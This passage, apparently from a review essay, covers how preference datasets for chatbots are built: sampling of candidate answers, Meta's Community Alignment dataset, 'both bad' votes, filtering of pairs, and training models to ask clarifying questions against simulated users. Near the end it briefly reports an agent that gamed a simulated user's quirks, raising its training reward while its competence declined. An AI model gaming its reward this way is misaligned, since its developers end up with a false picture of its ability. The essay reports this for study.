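Some datasets draw on several models to add variety. In PRISM, the first answers in each conversation came from 21 models. Later answers came only from the model the annotator had preferred at first, so the options depended on the annotator's tastes, which can cause choice-set confounding. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) paired answers from two of 17 models. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset with five candidate answers per prompt, generated by set-ups ranging from a fairly strong model to a deliberately weak one. These answers should differ in quality, but all five may still take the same approach to the question.

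Independent sampling is a slow way to find a rare kind of answer. If each answer has probability p of serving some want, the chance that at least one of n answers does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If p, the chance that an answer satisfies the annotator's want, is 4%, a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including at least one that does. Raising that chance to 60% takes 23 answers. In a pair, only one of the two answers satisfies the want about 8% of the time. In all other pairs, the want cannot affect the annotator's choice, so those pairs provide no information about it.

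Earlier preference training may partly explain why samples are so alike. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes "preference collapse", in which training towards a learned reward concentrates a model's output on a few high-scoring kinds of answer, even if the reward would support a wider range. If developers sample their next dataset from that model, annotators will choose from a narrower range of answers.

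People also pick a winner less often when the candidates are similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters named no winner in 44% of votes between two versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when they did pick a winner between versions, they agreed with each other more than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Based on the overall scores, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. This makes sense if similar answers share most of the features people care about, so that one small difference settles the choice. Comparing similar models may therefore be a good way to measure small differences, but it can't show how much people would like something quite different.

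### What people chose and what models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether ordinary samples cover the range of people's preferences. It measured this range along two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

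The team had some evidence that these two dimensions matter for chatbots. In a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries, participants who disliked all the ready-made answers could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their own preferred answers to four prompts. Of four value dimensions from earlier literature, these two best distinguished what people wanted, though the researchers acknowledge that the pilot may have missed other dimensions.

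For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them, from answers the same model had written to those specifications. They scored secular-rational and self-expression answers 1, balanced answers 0.5, and traditional and survival answers 0, then averaged each person's scores.

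The researchers also had 21 models answer the same prompts. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. It matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

People's scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. The models' English answers nearly all fell at the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

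The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it leaves out every choice of the default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression answer, which gave that side two of the four options. But excluding them causes a red bus problem. Suppose 60% of people want a self-expression answer and half of them pick the default version. Without the default choices, self-expression answers make up 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%, so the population looks further from the models than it is. When the default was included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial share in every country stayed on the survival side. Scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

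The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly 14 of the 20 each person saw. If Americans chose the default on 61% of those, five or six choices remain, fewer than three per dimension. Averages of so few choices vary a lot by chance. If everyone picked at random among the three curated answers, and each score came from three picks, about 40% of people would score at or above the balanced point on both dimensions. So if the lowest model scores were near that point, chance alone would give almost the same figure. People surely do not choose at random, but some of the variation in their scores must be noise.

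The survey also restricted participants to choosing one of four answers from a single model, so their choices could not show whether they would have preferred something else. The results therefore don't show that chatbots serve 41% of people and fail the rest. The evidence that the models resemble one another is stronger because it doesn't depend on the participants' scores.

### Negatively correlated sampling

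When the researchers drew four ordinary answers to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, since more random wording does not necessarily mean more varied values.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which generates candidate responses together so that including one makes similar ones less likely. They implement it with only an instruction, which asks one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, so that each response can depend on the earlier ones. This raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

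For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one suggested that the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed starting with five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity.

These answers give the user a real choice, but only among the differences that the model produces. The word "values" also steers the model towards some differences and away from others. An annotator who wants a shorter answer, a follow-up question or a correct date may not find it in any of the four candidates. Zhang and colleagues say that their evidence for the method is weaker than their evidence against ordinary sampling, because they tested the method on only two kinds of preference. They give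 examples of other kinds of variety but do not measure them.

Asking for more varied answers may also produce some that few people want. Llama generated the curated survey answers under a similar instruction to take different perspectives, and Americans still preferred its default answer most of the time.

### Training on three versions of the same dataset

Zhang and colleagues made three versions of PRISM with the same prompts to test whether the choice of candidate answers affects what a model can learn. One version kept the original answers from 21 models, one had independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and one had negatively correlated samples from the same model. A model judge labelled each set of four answers by picking the one closest to a target value, such as traditional values.

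They then tried to move two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, towards each target. One method put ten prompts and their preferred answers into the model's instructions. The other three fine-tuned the model by imitating the preferred answers, by direct preference optimisation, or by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers the judge favours. The same judge then compared the adapted model's answers with the original's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives the range across the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes.

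| Target | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a move from near chance to around 70–90%. That fits most of the results, but not those for secular-rational values, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way and had little room to improve. The ten-example method gained much less for every target except self-expression. Still, negatively correlated samples from one model beat the answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of target, method and model size. The exception was the smaller model with ten examples of survival values, where the win rate was 43% with the negatively correlated samples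 and 49% with the 21-model data.

The judge, rather than a person, labelled the training pairs. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, its accuracy was 85.8% for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension. They argue that these errors matter little here, because the question is whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever those are. This is a good defence of the negative result, because if training can't teach a model the preferences of a judge that consistently applies one criterion, it will probably do no better with those of people, who also care about accuracy, length and tone.

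For the same reason, the high win rates are less informative about real annotators, whose choices would give a weaker signal about any single value. The judge also considered only the target value, so an adapted model could win even with worse answers.

Another problem with the GRPO results is that the penalty for moving away from the starting model differed between datasets. The researchers increased it because some models trained on independent samples collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. In most cases, the penalty was therefore stronger for independent samples than for negatively correlated ones, which alone would keep the win rates for independent samples closer to 50%. Direct preference optimisation gives a fairer comparison because its penalty was the same across datasets, apart from one adjustment for the larger model and self-expression. With that method,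 the smaller model's win rate for traditional values was 49% and 56% on the two independent datasets and 81% on the negatively correlated one.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The researchers count 27,172 comparisons in PRISM, 1% of them not in English.

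Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose among four answers at each turn. They began with prompts the researchers had prepared and then wrote their own. In the first turn, three of the answers were negatively correlated samples and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated samples.

At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, which helps separate lasting tastes from the noise in the survey scores.

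The dataset also has gaps. One family of models generated all the candidate answers. The researchers asked for prepared prompts that avoided politics, health and several other sensitive subjects, though annotators could raise some of these in their own prompts. The task instructions were in English, and people over 55 had trouble with the annotation tool. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Under the published instructions, annotators choose a preferred answer. The instructions mention rejecting a task only when something is wrong with the chat or the tool, so an annotator who disliked all four answers still had to pick one.

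*PLURAL* (2026) instead starts from values that people have already stated. A language model receives a person's demographic profile and answers to a values survey, then writes prompts, each with one response the person should prefer and one they should reject. These responses can express values that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. However, nobody chose between the two responses, so the data depend on the model's prediction of how, for example, someone's views on religion would affect which chatbot answers they like. The survey also limited respondents to fixed lists of answers.

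### When neither answer is good enough

More varied candidates are more likely to include one that suits the annotator, but sometimes none does. For such cases, Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 scale, which runs from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", has a separate label, "Neither response is valid". Three to five people judged each pair, and the team removed the pair from the dataset if any of them chose that label.

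This rule can discard a lot of data. If each annotator independently rejected 10% of pairs, the team would lose 27% of pairs with three annotators and 41% with five. Real rejections probably cluster on the same bad pairs, so the loss would be smaller, but pairs with more annotators are still more likely to be discarded.

The standard training method does not use the label anyway, because the Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on the gap between two scores. A pair scoring −5 and −3 has the same penalty as one scoring 3 and 5. A reward model trained this way can learn that one bad answer is better than another, but not that both are bad. Developers who train on images face the same limit. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a dataset of judgments about pictures of public spaces that includes a neutral option. Direct preference optimisation needs a winner and a loser, so the project had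 to reduce its richer feedback to a single preference per pair before training.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, show one way to keep this information. They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to predict how well each of 130 models would do on a given prompt. Arena voters can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. To use the last option, one version of the method adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score fixed at zero. If the two real models score s_A and s_B, then

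$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Voters choose "both bad" 6% of the time when both models score 2, and 79% of the time when both score −2. The Bradley-Terry model would treat these two pairs identically, since each is an even match. The fixed zero gives the scores an absolute meaning, and because the scores depend on the prompt, a developer could look for prompts on which every model scores badly. Such a prompt may point to an unmet need, though the developer could not tell from the scores what was missing.

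Public rankings mostly rely on relative scores. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code published by LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry model with an extension that adjusts for style. A language model can therefore rank first on questions that no model answers well.

Ordinary ties are also hard to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues that ties depend more on how difficult and subjective the question is than on how closely matched the models are. Two models may both answer an easy question perfectly even if one is much better overall. This is another reason to record ties separately from cases where both answers fail.

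### A standard that moves

Treating "both bad" as a fixed zero assumes that people's standards stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that standards changed, using 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In their account, a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below a threshold of acceptability.

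Voters judged both answers bad in 17% of all battles in that period. For the same pair of unchanged models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The stronger model's win rate did not change in 2024, so voters were still ranking the answers the same way but had become less willing to accept either.

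The most obvious alternative explanation is that people asked harder questions over time. Controlling for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the monthly rise only to 1.57 points, but the data did not include the prompts, so these controls could miss some of the change. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points, which suggests that newcomers with higher standards were not the only cause. But the records identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same office.

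A drift this large would distort absolute scores. Under the formula with the imaginary bad model, two equally good models rejected together 15.5% of the time would each score about 1.0. At 23.3%, they would each score 0.5, even if neither model had changed. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge some unchanged models in every period as a reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team that collects "neither" labels over several months could make the same correction by repeating a few fixed pairs in each round.

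Arena visitors chose "both bad" far more readily than the survey respondents in earlier experiments opted out. But like any opt-out, a "both bad" vote doesn't show what the visitor wanted instead.

### Which pairs make good training data

The usual reason for dropping bad pairs is that good ones train better models. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *AIR*. They had a language model score answers from 0 to 9, built pairs from the scores, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with direct preference optimisation. They varied the score of the preferred answer while keeping the spread of score gaps similar. The trained model averaged 9.35 points higher across the benchmarks when the preferred answer scored at least 8 than when it scored 6 or less.

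Gaps of 2 or 3 points worked better than gaps of 1 point, where the ranking is less reliable, and much better than gaps of 4 or more, where the difference may be too obvious to teach the model much.

These results are about benchmark performance, and a model assigned all the scores. Hard prompts are more likely to get low-scoring answers, so the high and low groups probably contained different kinds of prompt. Some of the 9.35 points may come from that difference.

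Filtering by quality tends to hide unmet needs because it is most likely to remove prompts that no available model handles well. The finished dataset may then look as if every request had a good answer. A reward model trained on it must also extrapolate when it scores poor answers. Developers could avoid some of this loss by leaving the filtered-out pairs out of ordinary preference training but keeping a list of their prompts as ones that need better candidate answers.

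He and colleagues also tested which models the answers should come from. Comparisons between a model's own answers, known as on-policy data, are attractive because they cover the kinds of text the model produces, and a reward learned from other models' answers might be unreliable on that text. Pairing one answer from the model being trained with one from another model worked best. It beat using only other models' answers by 1.38 points and using only the model's own answers by 2.56 points.

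The preferred answer needs to come sometimes from the model being trained and sometimes from another model. Training on a balanced mix gave an average score of 29.4 across three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the preferred answer always came from the model being trained, and to 15.9 when it always came from another model. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what made it good. Adding an unusual source of candidates could cause the same problem if its answers nearly always win or nearly always lose.

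On-policy comparisons, which compare a chatbot's own samples, can correct a reward model's errors about the kinds of answers the chatbot already writes. They do little to help the reward model learn a preference that the chatbot never satisfies, because new samples will usually also leave out the kind of answer that would satisfy it.

Some developers also filter pairs by whether another reward model agrees with the recorded choice. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets. In four of them, a separate reward model scored the preferred answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They treat the disagreements as a sign of unreliable data. They combined this signal with ratings of prompt quality and other information to build a dataset that was 30% smaller than the best of the five and did better on key benchmarks.

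When developers filter out human choices that conflict with a reward model's scores, many of the choices they remove are probably mistakes or near-ties, and removing them helps. But a choice may also conflict with the scores because the annotator has unusual tastes. If 20% of people want blunt answers and the reward model has learned to score gentle ones higher, the filter will tend to delete the choices of that 20%. Developers who want to learn about minority preferences should check whose choices they are removing.

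### What explanations and edits add

When the preferred answer is both warmer and more accurate, a written explanation can show which quality mattered to the annotator. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons, and HelpSteer3 asked annotators for a justification of 10 to 50 words.

When people explain a choice, they tend to describe what the best answer did well, so asking what was missing is more useful for finding unmet needs. PRISM generally asked for open comments after the conversation, and one comment read, "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". If none of the answers asked a question, no ranking of them could have shown this.

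Explanations also help with quality control. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that asking voters for reasons could discourage careless votes. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers grade a sample of their annotators' explanations and removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor ones or appeared to have copied them.

It is less clear how much explanations improve training. He and colleagues found that asking a model annotator to explain its scores raised later performance by at most 0.28 points. This is little evidence about human explanations, because the model's explanations served only to produce the scores and the trained model never saw them. A model annotator also has no private wants to reveal, whereas a person may mention something the developers had not thought of.

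Letting users edit a response adds an option to the set. The PRISM user who asked about South Africa's president might have cut the longer answer down to "Cyril Ramaphosa". That edit would be evidence that the user preferred the short version, which neither model had offered, to the original. Participants in Meta's pilot who wrote their own answers supplied the same kind of information, though the researchers used it to choose value dimensions, not to train a model.

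Even after editing, an answer may not be what the user wanted most. People may stop editing once a text is good enough, and someone who fixes a few sentences may never consider a different approach. Editing also requires knowledge the user may lack. For example, a user who doesn't know who the president is can shorten the answer but can't correct a wrong name.

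## Training and testing question-asking models with simulated users

A model can also find out what people want by asking them, so it doesn't have to rely on the answers on offer. Questions can resolve an ambiguous request when the user already knows the answer, such as how many people are coming when someone asks for a table at an Italian restaurant. They can also uncover an unmet need, which the user may not have mentioned because nothing on offer served it, or may not have worked out yet. Most training methods address only ambiguous requests.

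*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why unformed wants are harder to find. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral draft, and asks for a unique tone. The model asks what kind of tone, but the user doesn't know. The user has to read one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant before realising that they want an essay that is restrained but still revealing.

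Other unmet needs are clear to the person who has them. A shopper who wants unsalted peanuts could say so if asked what was missing from the shelf, but not if asked only which of two salted packs they preferred.

### Open-ended questions

Much of the current work builds on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 interviewed people about which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. In one version GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, in another yes-or-no questions, and in a third it invented cases for people to judge. After five minutes, it had to predict each person's answers to new cases.

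The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a description of their preferences instead of being interviewed. The interviews led to better predictions than the descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. The descriptions could be wrong as well as incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

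Participants also reported that the questions brought up considerations they had not anticipated, which is promising for finding unmet needs. But the test scored GPT-4 only on its predictions about cases that the researchers had collected or written. Learning that a participant wanted a kind of article not among those cases would not have improved its score.

### How the training works

Li and colleagues only gave GPT-4 instructions. Training a model to ask better questions takes many thousands of conversations, so developers usually replace people with simulated users. A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that plays a user with preset hidden preferences. A typical training loop has five steps:

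1. The developer takes a complete description of what a user wants and hides part of it.
2. The model in training receives a request that leaves out the hidden part.
3. The model asks questions, and the simulated user answers them from the complete description.
4. The model produces a final result, and a judge, usually another language model, scores it against the hidden preferences.
5. The developer repeats this many times and adjusts the model so that the kinds of questions that led to high scores become more likely.

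M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, explain what makes a question useful. If a is a question, o the user's answer, y the final result and U(y) its value to the user, the question is worth

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

The value of a question is the expected value of the best result after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best result without asking. Suppose a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, is equally likely to want an oak or a pine table, and the right wood is worth 1 point. A model that guesses scores 0.5 points on average and one that asks scores 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If the picture is for a cereal advertisement and the type of wood doesn't matter, the question is worth 0.

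In practice, the model has to learn which questions are valuable from the scores. M R and colleagues used detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between one and 15 details from each. With k hidden details, the reward for a final description y is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y)$$

where χ_i(y) is 1 if y includes hidden detail i and 0 if it does not. The model attempts each request 32 times, and training compares each attempt with the average. Suppose there are five hidden details and the average reward is 0.5. An attempt that recovers four details scores 0.8, or 0.3 above average, so training makes its questions more likely. One that recovers two scores 0.4 and becomes less likely. Details that are easy to guess from the request raise the average along with the individual scores, so the model gets little credit for them.

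Developers can use the same conversations for preference learning. They pair a successful conversation with a less successful one, and direct preference optimisation then makes the model favour the first.

### What the trained models learned

M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on 78 new descriptions. The table shows the share of hidden details that its final descriptions included. When the model asked questions, it could ask one for each hidden detail.

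| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Questions to a simulated user who answers them all | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The model recovered far more details only when it could ask about them, so it had learned to ask and not just to guess. It was less good at deciding when to stop asking, and recovered fewer details when it made that decision itself than when the number of questions was fixed. A second version, trained with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, did no better with impatient users than the first.

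The trained model's questions were also much longer. When the model could decide how many questions to ask, the gains from training ranged from 45 to 58 percentage points. Controlling for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final description reduced the gains to between 6 and 17 points. This adjustment probably removes too much, since a good question tends to get a fuller answer. But part of the improvement may come from asking for more at once.

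Unusually, the team also ran a preregistered test with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The conversation raised the generated image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner with the trained model, though those conversations contained more words. The skill therefore carried over to real people, but the gain in similarity was small, and the study did not establish whether people were more satisfied with the images.

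*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for the questions it asks, not for completing the task. The researchers created 25,000 dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants, with deliberate ambiguities. During training, the model earns points for putting its reasoning and question in the required format, and for a judge's rating of the question's relevance, clarity and similar qualities. The researchers then measured how often the model completed tasks with a simulated user.

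| Model | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Trained to imitate good dialogues | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Trained by direct preference optimisation | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Trained by SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

Imitation clearly helped less than training on the consequences of asking. The 0.4-point gap between reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation is well within the reported variation, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training dialogues, judged the questions and played the user, so the smaller model may have learned to ask the kinds of questions that Claude handles well. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing drew on the same part of the original booking dataset, and that the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions.

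A third method, described in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025), uses no reinforcement learning. It starts with a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A language model writes questions that would reveal each part of the profile, then deletes the parts one by one, from the most specific to the most general. In the paper's example, a limited interest in animated musicals is deleted first, then favourite directors, and finally genres. In reverse, these steps show which question to ask next, given what is already known. The team trained a Gemma model to produce that question from the partial profile. The idea comes from diffusion models, which learn to create images by reversing the gradual addition of noise.

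The trained model began with broad questions and moved to narrower ones. After up to ten questions, the researchers compared the profile it had assembled with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of word overlap. Training the model raised its ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and its BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49. The simulated user in these conversations had trained on the same generated questions, which probably helped. The trained model also scored higher than the untrained one when an ordinary Gemini model played the user.

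All three methods assume that the user has an answer ready. The film profiles would probably also miss a wish for a kind of film that nobody had made, because a language model wrote them from people's ratings of existing films.

### Helping people form a preference

Kim and colleagues designed a simulated user that cannot describe everything it will eventually want. Its preferences form a tree that runs from general to specific. For example, it may first want a poem about an animal, then discover that it wants the animal to be a pet, and then that it wants a cat. The simulated user can mention only the preferences it has already discovered. It discovers a new one when the model asks about it directly or shows an example that satisfies it, and near misses can also add up to a discovery. The model earns a point for each discovery and loses up to a point for a long response.

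This changes which behaviour gets rewarded. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help a simulated user that has not discovered it wants a cat, but showing it a draft about a cat may. Instructing Llama 3.1 8B to help users discover their preferences, without training it, made it worse on all three tasks tested because it mostly asked questions the simulated users could not answer. Training usually helped, though it did not improve Llama's results in technical writing. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B's discovery score was 35.2% without instructions, 39.0% with them and 45.2% after the full training.

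The researchers also had 75 people each do a writing task with one of three versions of Qwen. With the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for the version with instructions. If the groups were of equal size, these figures correspond to 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained and ordinary versions differed by only one person. Some participants felt that the trained model had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming or too standardised.

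DiscoverLLM comes closer than the other methods to finding unmet needs, but it still works from a preset tree of preferences. A language model built each tree from an existing story, article or drawing, so the tree contains only preferences that a finished work had already satisfied. The discovery score also leaves out any preference that none of the compared models uncovered. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but it excludes the preferences that were hardest to find.

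### Interviewing for software requirements

Software developers have long had to draw out needs that clients don't mention. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this. It contains 101 website projects of ten types, such as online shops and dashboards. For each project, annotators wrote a full specification and a short initial request, then listed what the request left out. These 632 hidden requirements, about six per project, concern how users interact with the site, what content it shows, and how it looks.

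The model being tested plays the interviewer and can ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 plays the client, who reveals a hidden requirement only in response to a relevant question. GPT-5.2 also judges which requirements each question uncovered. The researchers tested seven models, both with and without written reasoning before each question.

| Interviewer | Found without reasoning | Found with reasoning |
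|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 7% |

No model found more than 1% of the style requirements, even though style made up a substantial part of the list. DeepSeek found 48% of the interaction requirements and 46% of the content requirements. Clients can usually answer a question about colours or layout, so the most likely explanation is that the models did not ask. If so, an instruction to cover visual style might fix much of the problem, and newer models may do better even without one.

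The low overall scores are harder to interpret. Claude stopped after about six turns, which limited how much it could find. GPT-5.2 used nearly all 20 turns and still found fewer than one requirement per project on average. It may have asked poor questions, or sensible ones about matters not on the list. A good interviewer might ask about data protection or the budget, but neither fits the three categories.

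Other tests have produced much higher scores. According to *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026), an interviewing chatbot called LLMREI elicited up to 73.7% of requirements in 33 simulated interviews, about as many as human interviewers. That figure is a maximum from a different set of interviews, so it is compatible with Jin and colleagues' lower results. The difference suggests that the share of requirements found depends heavily on which requirements are listed and how the judge counts them.

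### When the right question earns nothing

The hidden list of preferences is itself a restricted set. Suppose the annotators did not think to include screen-reader support for a website. In Jin and colleagues' test, the simulated client is told to say politely that it does not care about anything off the list, but a real client might have said that screen-reader support was essential. The film study likewise records "No Preference" whenever the profile lacks an answer, which treats missing information as indifference.

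When a simulated user has a fixed list of hidden details, a test gives no credit for a good question about anything else, and training can discourage such questions. If a model may ask five questions about five hidden details, a question about anything else uses up a turn and tends to lower its reward. Over thousands of conversations, this could teach the model to stop asking about needs the designers overlooked. A high score therefore shows that a model can recover the kinds of preferences its designers listed, which is useful for ambiguous requests but weak evidence that it can find unmet needs.

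Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that the skill extends beyond the training tasks. One version of Llama, trained on creative writing, had a discovery score of 54.6% on new tasks such as travel plans and website components, compared with 48.8% for the best baseline. But the preferences in those tasks came from the same kind of tree. A stricter test would leave a whole category of needs, such as accessibility, out of training and check whether the model still asked about it.

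More varied simulations have not removed the problem. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), a model has to infer an unstated preference from a simulated user's tone and reactions, but that preference stays fixed. The users in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) change their minds during a conversation, but the researchers start with the final request and construct the earlier ones to lead up to it, so the final request is still known in advance.

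### How simulated users differ from people

Even with a complete list, a simulated user may not behave like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, served by the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

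The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving more information at the start and complaining less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A person might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulated customer gives a full name, an email address and an order number. An agent that practises with simulated customers therefore has less need to learn to ask for these details.

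Developers who train models to ask questions usually tell the simulated user not to volunteer anything. This creates a mismatch with real users, who sometimes mention things unprompted. Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against 33 real interviews about software for a hair salon and a ski resort. It failed to disclose information in 13% of the cases where the real client had disclosed it, and disclosed information in 8% of the cases where the real client had not. This is fairly good agreement, but the researchers had told the simulated client which questions were relevant. They also could not tell from this check whether a list of requirements was complete.

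A simulation's accuracy can depend on whom it represents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Switching the language model that played the shopper changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The topic also matters. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's preferences about articles and email addresses well, but not their moral judgments.

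Automatic scoring adds another source of error. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the benchmark scored each conversation by checking whether the final database matched the expected one. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. They also judged that the task had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of the conversations marked as successes.

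Making simulated users more realistic has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings, but in a small trial the instructions made one simulated user less like people overall. Another approach is to train models to act like users. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), models trained this way revealed their wishes more selectively and often rephrased them, and assistants struggled more with these simulated users. But one of the models, UserLM-8b, scored 62 out of 100 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison with real customers, while the best ordinary language model scored 76. A newer version, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), still falls well short of real conversations on measures of naturalness.

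A model can also learn to exploit a particular simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent's training reward kept rising while its competence declined, because the agent was adapting to the quirks of the language model playing the user. More varied replies from the simulated user reduced the problem. Despite this risk, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants through simulation consistently rely on role-playing language models.

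Tests with people can reveal many of these problems, but not if researchers also assign what those people want. Zhou and colleagues' participants played customers with assigned goals, and M R and colleagues' participants described a photograph they could see the whole time. The researchers could score the results because they knew what each participant was supposed to want, but participants had no reason to mention needs of their own.

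## Checking unmet needs with real people

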